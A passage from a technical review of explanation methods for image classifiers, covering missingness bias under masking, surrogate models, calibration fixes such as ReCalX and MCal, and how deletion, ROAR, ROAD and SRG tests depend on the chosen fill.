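Layer masking can work less well than grey masking for a convolutional network trained on pictures with grey areas. With random patches removed, a ResNet-50 trained this way had an average accuracy of 0.723 with grey masking and 0.605 with layer masking. EfficientNet, which had similar training, scored 0.661 with grey and 0.561 with layer masking. These networks had learned to ignore grey patches, but not to handle the padded edges that layer masking creates.

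## Training or correcting a model to handle masked images

A ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches handled grey masks well, so another remedy is to train a model on masked images or correct its outputs for them. Some researchers train the classifier itself on images with parts hidden. Others leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the classifier's output for the whole image from the visible part. A third approach is to freeze the classifier and correct its outputs with a simple formula.

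### Training the classifier itself

The first approach hides a random set of patches in each training image but keeps the image's true label $y$. Training minimises the average of $-\log f_y(x_S)$, where $x_S$ is the visible part. If 60% of the photographs that match a certain set of visible patches show a dog and 40% show a cat, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) proves that, in general, the ideal network outputs the true probability of each class given the visible part.

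According to *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a model trained with zeros in place of hidden features also learns to treat a zero as a missing value. This is ambiguous when some real values are zero, as in a photo of a black ski mask where zero encodes black. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) resolves the ambiguity by giving the model the feature mask as an extra input, so that it can learn to tell real zeros from masked ones. A transformer with attention masking doesn't need this input, because the hidden patches never enter the calculation.

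Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half of each image's patches blacked out, and their results show that retraining on masked images can work. But explanations of the retrained classifier may not hold for the original, which matters if the original stays in use.

### What a surrogate learns

Frye and colleagues proposed surrogates as a way to estimate conditional removal, the average of the classifier's output over what the hidden part could be, without generating any pixels. The surrogate $g$ sees only $x_S$, and training adjusts it to minimise

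$$\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,g(X_S)\bigr)\bigr],$$

the average KL divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the complete image and the surrogate's probabilities for the visible part. (This is the version that Covert, Kim and Lee use.)

To see what the best surrogate does, fix one visible part $x_S$. Many complete images $X$ contain it, and the surrogate must give the same answer for all of them. Write $\bar f_k = \mathbb{E}[f_k(X) \mid x_S]$ for the classifier's average probability of class $k$ over those images. Expanding the KL divergence gives

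$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k f_k(X)\ln f_k(X)\,\Big|\,x_S\Bigr] - \sum_k \bar f_k \ln g_k(x_S).$$

The first term doesn't contain $g$. The second depends on the classifier only through its average, because $\ln g_k(x_S)$ is the same for every $X$ and comes out of the expectation. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k \bar f_k \ln \bar f_k$ turns the whole expression into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\bar f\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr) + C,$$

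where $C$ measures how much the classifier's outputs vary among the images that contain $x_S$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the minimum is at $g(x_S) = \bar f$. That is exactly conditional removal.

For example, suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for three quarters of the matching images and 0.1 for the rest. The best surrogate outputs 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. With two classes, reversing the arguments of the divergence and minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f)$ would average the log odds instead and give 0.75. Minimising squared error gives 0.7 again.

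The derivation also requires masks that don't depend on the image, as Covert and colleagues note in *Explaining by Removing*. If masks followed the outlines of objects, the surrogate would learn to use those outlines to make predictions, a problem called mask leakage.

A surrogate is more useful for explaining an existing classifier than a classifier trained on masked images, because the surrogate copies the existing classifier's mistakes. Suppose 40% of the photographs that match some patches of grey fur and snow show wolves, but the existing classifier relies too much on snow and gives "wolf" an average probability of 0.7 on them. Given only those patches, an ideal surrogate would output 0.7, while an ideal classifier trained on masked images would output 0.4.

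### A surrogate for vision transformers

Covert, Kim and Lee tested surrogates on ten ImageNet classes, photographs of 37 pet breeds, and X-rays of bones and joints that doctors had labelled normal or abnormal. The classifiers were vision transformers with 196 patches per image. Each surrogate started as a copy of the classifier and used attention masking. For each training example, the researchers drew the number of visible patches at random, with every number equally likely, and then chose which patches to show.

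They compared the surrogate with several ways of removing patches from the unmodified classifier: attention masking, black patches (zeros), token vectors set to zero, and patches from other images. They measured the KL divergence between the output for the complete image and the output for the masked one. Most methods did well with less than a quarter of the patches missing. As more patches were removed, the unmodified classifier's outputs moved further from the complete-image output, even with attention masking. The surrogate stayed closest throughout, and a second surrogate that received zeros instead of masked attention did about equally well. This suggests that once a transformer has had this training, it matters little whether missing patches are filled or left out.

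The comparison is informative on new images, even though training minimised the same quantity that the test measured. In the derivation, the term $C$ is the same for every removal method, so any difference in this quantity between two methods is a difference in their distance from conditional removal.

The researchers then trained another transformer, the explainer, to output the Shapley values of all 196 patches in one run. It can be trained without knowing the correct Shapley values. The loss penalises the gap between the sum of the explainer's scores for the visible patches and the change in the surrogate's output relative to a fully masked image. The usual sampling method needed about 120,000 runs of the model to match the explainer's accuracy. Training the explainer took 19 hours for the ImageNet classes and 60 hours for the X-rays, after which each explanation took 10 milliseconds.

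In a deletion test on the X-rays, the explainer scored 0.307 and the best of the competing methods 0.537 (lower is better). On the ImageNet classes, the scores were 0.691 and 0.779. The test used the surrogate to remove patches, which favours an explainer trained on that same surrogate. However, the explainer also did better than the other methods when the researchers measured accuracy with a separate model, trained from the start on masked images. The explainer's errors still worsened its score, since Shapley values that the researchers had sampled until they converged scored 0.589 on 100 of the ImageNet pictures.

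### Whether the surrogate explains another model

The surrogate's scores for masked images are estimates of $\bar f$, a quantity that the original classifier and the data define together. They can therefore help explain the classifier, even though they all come from a separate model with its own weights.

The reply succeeds for a perfect surrogate, because any model that reached the minimum training loss would give the same outputs, whatever its architecture and weights. The explanation is still narrower than many users expect, because conditional removal gives the same result for any two classifiers that agree on all real images. Frye and colleagues describe this as measuring dependence on a feature's information content rather than "algebraic dependence" on the feature.

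Covert, Kim and Lee find that their maps often highlight the sky in pictures of parachutes and the face of the man holding a fish, and they read this as a sign that the classifier relies on such cues. It may well do so, but the maps can't show that it does, because sky makes a parachute more likely and so raises $\bar f$ for "parachute" even if the classifier uses only the parachute.

The reply is weaker for real surrogates because their accuracy is hard to check. In the dog example, a perfect surrogate still has a loss of about 0.29, all of it from $C$. For photographs, $C$ is unknown, so a loss of 0.35 might mean a small error or a large one. Comparing two surrogates shows which is closer to the target, but not how far the better one is from it.

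When nothing is masked, the surrogate should also match the classifier exactly, which researchers can test directly. If it doesn't, its Shapley values add up to the wrong total. Another possible source of error is that random masks scatter over the picture, so the surrogate hardly ever trains on an image with one whole object hidden and everything else visible. Its prediction for an image with only the dog hidden is therefore partly an extrapolation, which the training was supposed to avoid.

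### Correcting confidence with a temperature

Correcting a frozen model takes much less compute than training one. The simplest correction changes only the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) measured how much masking disturbs calibration.

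Their correction, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With logits of 4 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the first class's probability from 0.98 to 0.88. ReCalX uses a different temperature for each range of masking levels, such as 40% to 50% hidden. The researchers fitted each temperature on 200 labelled images, using ten masked versions of each image.

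The table gives the calibration error on ImageNet at the worst masking level, with hidden regions set to zero. The error is a KL divergence, and 0 is perfect.

| Network | No correction | One temperature, fitted on complete images | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

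Calibrating the transformer on complete images made it worse on masked ones. Errors mostly grew as more of the image was masked, but ResNet-50's were largest when little was missing. Blurring the masked regions instead of filling them with zeros reduced the transformer's worst error to 0.037 but left ResNet-50's almost unchanged at 0.416.

Why this matters for explanations is clearest for methods that score a set of features $S$ by how much seeing it reduces the model's average loss, compared with seeing nothing. Decker and colleagues prove that this score equals

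$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\varnothing) + I(f_S;\,Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

Here $P_Y$ is the true class distribution, $f_\varnothing$ is the output for a fully masked image, $I$ is the information that the output for $S$ carries about the label, and CE is the calibration error. Two equally informative regions can therefore get different credit just because the model is more overconfident when given one of them.

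Their theory gives a much weaker guarantee for explanations of single images. It bounds the mean squared error of the attributions by twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. At $\delta = 0.05$ the second term alone is 4.9, which is already more than the largest possible squared error of 4, because Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1.

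The experiments are more encouraging. ReCalX made the explanations of all four networks change less when the researchers altered the image slightly, though a stable explanation isn't necessarily correct. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that the corrected maps match the objects' locations better, which is evidence of accuracy only if the network used the objects to make its predictions.

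Good calibration is also a weak requirement, since a model that ignores the image and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes the order of the classes, so a ResNet-50 that labels a masked flatworm "crossword puzzle" will still do so, but with lower confidence.

### MCal

Sridhar and colleagues wanted a correction that could change the predicted label. Their main example is a vision transformer trained on brain scans, which correctly predicts "tumor" from a complete scan or from only some of the relevant patches. But it predicts "healthy" when irrelevant patches are blacked out, even though the tumor is still visible.

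Their method, MCal, takes the vector $z$ of the frozen model's logits for a masked image and replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where, for $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ a vector of $m$ offsets. Suppose the model gives a masked scan 70% "healthy" and 30% "tumor". Lowering the "healthy" logit by 1.25 changes this to 40% and 60%. The offsets can do that much alone, while $W$ also lets the evidence for one class affect the score of another.

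To fit $W$ and $b$, the researchers run the model on complete images and on masked copies. They then minimise the cross-entropy between the corrected output for each copy and the model's top label for the complete image. This needs no true labels, but it also fits MCal to the model's mistakes. Fitting takes about five seconds.

The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the fitting could get stuck. For one image with target class $c$ and corrected logits $u = Wz + b$, the loss is

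$$-u_c + \ln\sum_k e^{u_k}.$$

The first term is linear in $u$ and the second is a standard convex function, so the loss is convex in $u$. Since $z$ is fixed, $u$ is an affine function of $W$ and $b$, which makes the loss convex in $W$ and $b$ too. The sum of the losses over many images is also convex. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the fitting always reaches the same solution. This is slightly too strong, because adding the same number to every offset leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many solutions are equally good. Convexity also guarantees only that the fitting can find a best map of this form for this loss, not that the map undoes the bias.

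Because the bias depends on how much is hidden, they recommend a separate map for each masking rate. For images, they used 16 rates, from 0/16 to 15/16 of the patches, and they apply the map whose rate is nearest to the fraction masked.

One study compared MCal with three other remedies: filling the masked areas with the average colour, retraining the model with each patch hidden with probability one half, and attention masking. It measured missingness bias as the KL divergence between how often each label was the model's top prediction with and without masks, averaged over the masking rates.

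| Images | Black patches, no correction | Average colour | Retraining | Attention masking | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |

MCal did best on two of the three, and retraining did best on the brain scans. MCal also had the lowest bias on three tables of medical data and, with a language model, on two sets of medical exam questions. Its accuracy on masked inputs matched or exceeded that of the uncorrected models.

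The comparison with retraining wasn't quite even, because MCal had a separate map for every masking rate while the retrained model used one set of weights for all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal map usually does worse than retraining. With longer training on tabular data, either method could do better.

### Is the bias superficial?

Sridhar and colleagues conclude from these results that missingness bias is often "a superficial artifact" of the model's outputs, not a flaw in how the network represents masked images. The results support part of this conclusion. MCal takes only the logits as input, so it can't restore information that the network has lost. Wherever it recovers the right label, the logits must still have held some evidence for that label.

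But the map is fitted to recover the original label whatever the mask hides, so the target is still "tumor" even when the mask covers the whole tumour. A map that recovers the label from other signs, such as a difference in contrast between scans of patients and of healthy people, fits as well as one that removes the effect of the black patches. The explanation would then understate the tumour's importance. The KL score can't reveal this because it depends only on the overall shares of the labels.

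The effect on explanations is harder to judge than the effect on labels. LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are both linear in the scores they summarise. If an explanation targets the logits and the same correction is applied for every mask, the offsets $b$ cancel, and the corrected attributions for a class are a weighted sum of the old attributions for all the classes. An offset that stops the model from predicting "healthy" for every input would therefore leave the attribution map unchanged. Explanations of probabilities can change, because the softmax isn't linear.

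Sridhar and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on the brain scans with a single map. They measured how far the score fell when only the top-ranked patches stayed visible, and how far it fell when those patches were removed. They found smaller drops with MCal in both cases. A better ranking would explain the first result, but a model that reacts less to any mask would explain both. The plotted drops are far too large for probabilities, so the scores are apparently logits. If so, a map that halved every logit would halve both drops without changing the ranking.

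The tests also cover only narrow tasks. The brain scans have four classes, so each map has 20 parameters. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, one map would have 1,001,000, and 16 of them would have 16 million, more than half as many as ResNet-50 itself. With so many parameters the map can memorise its training examples. For such cases Sridhar and colleagues suggest a penalty on large weights or a diagonal $W$, which needs only 2,000 parameters. But a diagonal map can't move evidence between classes, and the diagonal method in their own comparison left the bias at 0.127 on the brain scans and 0.202 on the chest X-rays, slightly worse than no correction. (They took that method from earlier work on calibration and may not have fitted it as they did MCal.)

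The case that prompted this research, a ResNet-50 that classifies half-masked photographs as mazes and crosswords, remains untested. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model.

### Does leaving out tokens remove the bias?

The results in the attention-masking column are hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' claim that leaving out tokens "side-steps" the problem. Attention masking gave a higher bias than black patches on the brain scans, and only a slightly lower bias on the other two sets of images. Results elsewhere were just as mixed. For the language model, attention masking cut the bias on one set of exam questions from 0.161 to 0.027. But XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees and accepts missing values, had twice as much bias on breast cancer data when it handled the missing values itself as when the researchers filled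 in averages.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the KL measure, which counts label changes even when the loss of evidence justifies them. A tumour may occupy only a few patches, so with 15 of 16 patches gone, "healthy" can be a reasonable answer whichever removal method is used. Jain and colleagues worked mostly with ImageNet photographs, in which a large object often remains recognisable from scattered patches.

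The bias may also come from the models themselves. Covert, Kim and Lee found that attention masking without further training breaks down as more patches are removed, and SigLIP 2's prediction almost always changed when nine tenths of its tokens were removed at the input. A transformer can run on any number of tokens, but it may not have learned to make good predictions from only a few. Measuring the bias under attention masking on only those scans where every tumour patch stays visible would separate the two explanations.

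## How removal methods are tested, and why the tests depend on the fill

Many of the comparisons in earlier sections relied on a deletion score, and the fill used in the test often made the result hard to interpret. Researchers use such tests because there are no ground-truth explanations to compare a map with, as Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. For example, nobody knows how much the snout contributed to the prediction "Pomeranian". Researchers can remove the regions that a map ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes, but then they need a removal method for the test too.

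### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, the researcher ranks an image's pixels by attribution and replaces them with a fill, starting at the top of the ranking. The score is the average probability of the class over all the steps, or the area under the curve that plots this probability against the share of pixels removed. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write it as

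$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_t(\text{image with the top } k \text{ pixels filled}),$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels and $f_t$ the probability of class $t$. A low score is good, because removing important pixels should lower the probability quickly. The insertion test starts with an image of pure fill and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good.

For example, a model might give an image with four patches a class probability of 0.9. If removing the patches in one order lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the deletion score is the mean of those values, 0.225. An order that gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.475. The score depends only on the order of the patches, so a map that gives two patches attributions of 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

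Showing only the top $k$ pixels is the same as removing the $N-k$ lowest-ranked ones, so insertion is the reverse of a deletion test that removes the least important pixels first. The top-k test that Jain and colleagues applied to LIME is one step of the deletion test, with the results counted over many images.

### Judging removal by removal

The tests are partly circular when the attribution method also removes pixels. In a linear model, deleting a pixel lowers the model's output by exactly the amount that occlusion with the same fill assigns to that pixel. Occlusion therefore gets the best possible deletion score with any fill, so the test can't be used to detect a poor choice of fill.

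Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured this effect in a ResNet-50. They computed Shapley values for superpixels with each of four fills, then tested each set of values with all four. The table shows how much the test score changed when the fills didn't match. Blücher and colleagues designed the score, which is explained below, and higher is better.

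| Fill in the test | Shapley values with average colour | With training photographs | With one colour from the image | With simple inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | −0.001 | −0.011 | −0.044 |
| Training photographs | −0.065 | 0 | −0.061 | −0.072 |
| One colour from the image | −0.007 | +0.002 | 0 | −0.036 |
| Simple inpainting | −0.070 | −0.048 | −0.062 | 0 |

Using the same fill for the explanation and the test gave the best score in three of the four rows and nearly the best in the fourth. When the test used simple inpainting, which continues the surrounding pixels into the gap, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same fill and 0.40 with the average colour. The best competing method, layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.35. It passes the network's output backwards through the layers without removing anything.

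Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values outperformed the other method. But they computed the Shapley values for whole superpixels, the same units that the test removes, whereas they had to average the other method's pixel scores within each superpixel. Some of the lead may come from this difference.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

When a score falls in a deletion test, the cause may be the lost content or the unfamiliar fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to eliminate the second cause with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

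1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

The new network has seen the fill throughout its training, so the fill is no longer unfamiliar. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.5%. Missing information therefore can't explain most of the original network's failure.

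Some popular methods did poorly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues tested plain gradients, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals. On all three of their datasets, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image, did no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and another, VarGrad, that takes their variance.

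The test takes a lot of computation. The study required training 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. Some of those datasets were for a reversed test that kept the highest-ranked pixels.

### Which model does ROAR test?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the new network isn't the one the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also note that if accuracy doesn't drop, the same information may remain elsewhere in the image.

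That second case can make a correct map look bad. For the classifier that recognises dogs by the snout alone, a correct map highlights the snout. But a new network trained on images with the snout removed can learn to use the ears, so its accuracy hardly falls. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes baselines made by a generative model, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

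Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration raises the same issue. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label, and removed the other 12 first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR.

But all 16 features shared a source of noise. A least-squares model will generally give the 12 features some weight because they help it cancel the noise in the other four. The original model therefore probably used them, and at least some of the fall in accuracy without retraining reflected that use. ROAR correctly shows that a model can manage without those features on this data, but it doesn't show how the original model worked.

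### Information in the mask

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the mask. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) already noted that the positions of the missing pixels give the network extra cues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* measured how much these positions reveal about an image's class, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained only on the masks from one variant of integrated gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete photographs.

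The paper explains the problem with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image. Then

$$I(C;x') = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add once the filled image is known. If the fill is a constant colour, the mask is easy to read off the image, so the third term is about zero and all the information leaked by the mask counts toward the left side.

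Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, with both equally likely, and a perfect map marks the object. Removing the object leaves no useful pixels, so the first term is zero. But the position of the grey area reveals the answer, so the second term is 1 bit. A retrained network can then reach 100% accuracy, which gives the perfect map the worst possible ROAR score. If the fill hid the mask completely, the third term would also be 1 bit and the total would be zero, as it should be.

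### ROAD: remove and debias

The same paper introduces a fill that makes the mask harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, each missing pixel gives one equation, and the computer solves the equations together. Adding a little random noise then keeps a network from recognising the filled pixels by their exact averages.

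The researchers compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. A good method should do well in both orders. With a constant fill and retraining, the method rankings from the two orders had a correlation of −0.01. One variant of integrated gradients was the worst of its group in one order and the best in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61.

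The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15 with a constant fill. When they removed the least important pixels first, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.94. They therefore dropped the retraining and called the new test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network rather than a retrained one, which answers the main objection to ROAR.

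The fill is still simple. When a whole object is missing, the equations fill the gap with a smooth transition between its edges, which may look no more like a photograph than a strong blur. Two removal orders can also agree because they share a bias.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias by blurring attribution maps before testing them. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81. A filter that spreads each map's highest values to neighbouring pixels had nearly the same effect.

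Blurring may average out noise and so make better use of the information already in a map. A simpler experiment by Song and colleagues avoids this problem because it chose what to remove without using any information about a network. They removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, either as random single pixels or as one random rectangle, and retrained a network each time. Accuracy was 71.0% after removing scattered pixels and 28.2% after removing a rectangle, so by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a much better explanation.

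The reason is that a network can predict an isolated pixel from its neighbours but not a whole region. This makes random pixels a questionable standard of comparison. It may also explain some of the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these two appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

### A linear model with two pixels

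Picard and colleagues examine how the fill affects deletion and insertion. They start with linear models, for which the best ranking can be worked out exactly. The model used earlier to compare baselines, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, gives the image $(0.1, 0.9)$ a score of 1.1. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.2 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the second matters more. Gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all rank the pixels this way.

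Adding noise to a pixel changes the score by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's original value. With noise of 0.5, the first pixel (weight 2) changes the score by 1 and the second (weight 1) by 0.5, so the first now matters more. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the same ranking.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the first group of methods is optimal for deletion with zeros and the second for deletion with noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Their proof for noise has a sign error. This noise raises the score when the weights are positive, but lower scores are better in this test. The table gives the average score over the two deletion steps.

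| Change to a removed pixel | First pixel removed first | Second pixel removed first | Better (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Second first |
| Add noise averaging 0.5 | 2.35 | 2.10 | Second first |
| Add noise averaging −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.10 | First first |
| Set to −1 | −2.05 | −1.90 | First first |

Their claim about noise holds if the test counts the size of the change in either direction, or if the noise lowers pixel values on average. The broader conclusion still holds after the correction, as the last row shows with a constant fill. On a scale from −1 to 1, switching the fill from mid-grey (0) to black (−1) reverses the best ranking.

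### Fifteen methods and eleven fills

For their main experiment, Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 11 fills, including zeros, the average colour, random colours, noise, shuffled pixels and pictures with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and it was just as unreliable for a vision transformer. A researcher who wants a new method to rank first could therefore choose a fill that favours it.

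The insertion rankings were much steadier for the ResNet-50, though less so for the transformer. To find out why, Picard and colleagues used the network's internal features to measure how far the altered image was from the nearest training image at every step. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it.

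This is partly because of how the tests work. Insertion starts from pure fill, so most of its steps use heavily altered pictures. In deletion, the probability is highest in the early steps, when the photograph is almost complete, so those steps contribute most of the area under the curve. Picard and colleagues think insertion rankings are stable because the highest score goes to the method that makes the picture familiar to the model fastest, and the fill has little effect on which method that is.

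However, these figures don't make deletion trustworthy, because the steps that contribute most to a method's score aren't necessarily the ones that separate it from other methods. If two methods both keep the probability at 0.9 for the first few steps, those steps add the same amount to both scores. The difference between the scores comes from the steps where the probability drops, and the fill itself may cause that drop.

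### An optimised fill

The usual fills forced a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image similar to those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by how much the logits shrank, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image.

To improve on this trade-off, they computed a fill for each network, the image that brings its last internal features as close to zero as possible. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. They fixed the strengths $r$ at their average over the dataset, so that the result would have the same mix of coarse and fine detail as real photographs. They then searched for the phases $\varphi$ that minimise

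$$\bigl\lVert f_\ell\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $f_\ell$ gives the features that enter the network's last layer. If these features are all zero, only the last layer's constants determine the logits. This fill removed more information than the usual ones while staying closer to the training data.

The search may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. It makes the image uninformative as a whole, but the test pastes pieces of it into photographs, where the pieces' edges and the surrounding pixels can produce new features. A better balance on these two measures also doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

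Picard and colleagues advise against filling removed regions with generated content in tests. In one example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it. A correct map ranks the snow as most important, but when the test removes the snow, an inpainting program fills the gap with more snow, so the prediction doesn't change and the correct map gets a bad score. In another example, a random mask and a structured one led to nearly the same reconstruction, so the two maps behind them would get similar deletion scores.

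### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that would rank attribution methods the same way with any fill. They tested six methods and a random ranking on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 ways, combining five fills, four numbers of superpixels and two ResNet-50 networks with different training. Removing the most important superpixels first, which is the usual order, produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. In the usual order, for example, integrated gradients came first among three of the methods when training photographs filled the gaps, and last when a diffusion model did.

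They trace much of this to the score of a random ranking. Let $R$ be the average probability when superpixels are removed in random order. With a harsh fill, $R$ might be 0.2. No method can then beat the random ranking by more than 0.2 in the usual deletion test, because probabilities can't go below zero. When the removal order is reversed, the limit is 0.8. With a gentle fill and $R$ at 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. Each test therefore separates good methods from bad ones only with certain fills.

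Their solution is to add the two gains:

$$\text{SRG} = (R - \text{MIF}) + (\text{LIF} - R) = \text{LIF} - \text{MIF}.$$

Here MIF is the score when the most important superpixels are removed first, LIF is the score when the least important are removed first, and SRG is the symmetric relevance gain. The random score cancels, and the largest possible SRG is always 1. If a fill lowers the probability by the same amount whichever superpixels it covers, that effect cancels too.

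With SRG, the 40 tests gave only seven different rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across the tests. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the two separate gains.

Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, and found SRG as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that the results differ because Blücher and colleagues hadn't included fills that remove a lot of information. The larger number of methods may also have contributed, since methods with similar scores can swap ranks after a small change in those scores. Counting how often methods with very different scores swapped ranks would make the two studies easier to compare.

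SRG can't cancel effects that depend on which regions are covered, such as a strong outline against a bright sky. A ranking that is stable across fills can also still be wrong, since a test that always favoured smooth maps would give much the same ranking with every fill.

The two groups also disagree about what makes a good fill. Blücher and colleagues cover random superpixels and consider a fill reliable if the probability of the original class stays high, because the network can then still use what is visible. Picard and colleagues consider a fill effective if the logits fall. If half of a dog is hidden and the probability of "dog" remains 0.9, the fill may have let the network recognize the visible half, or it may have redrawn the hidden half.

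Blücher and colleagues have some evidence for the first explanation. The diffusion model kept the probability highest, and in a vision transformer it gave results close to those from leaving the superpixels out, a method that can't redraw anything. But those superpixels were chosen at random, while the husky example removes the region that the classifier relies on. A good match on random masks doesn't guarantee much in that case.

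### Current tests, and methods trained on them

Researchers still use simple fills in these tests. Schinagl and colleagues (2026) give a black image, an average-coloured image and a blurred copy of the photograph as examples of the blank reference. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) used an average colour in their deletion test. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) used SRG, also with an average colour, on the grounds that it is more reliable than either removal order alone.

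Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for a small region that is enough to preserve a network's output. During the search, they replace the rest of the photograph with a mixture of a blurred and a heavily distorted copy of it. They then test the resulting maps with two other fills, the average colour and ROAD's fill. Their version of the deletion test removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher score is better. Anyone comparing deletion scores from different papers therefore has to check the removal order as well as the fill.

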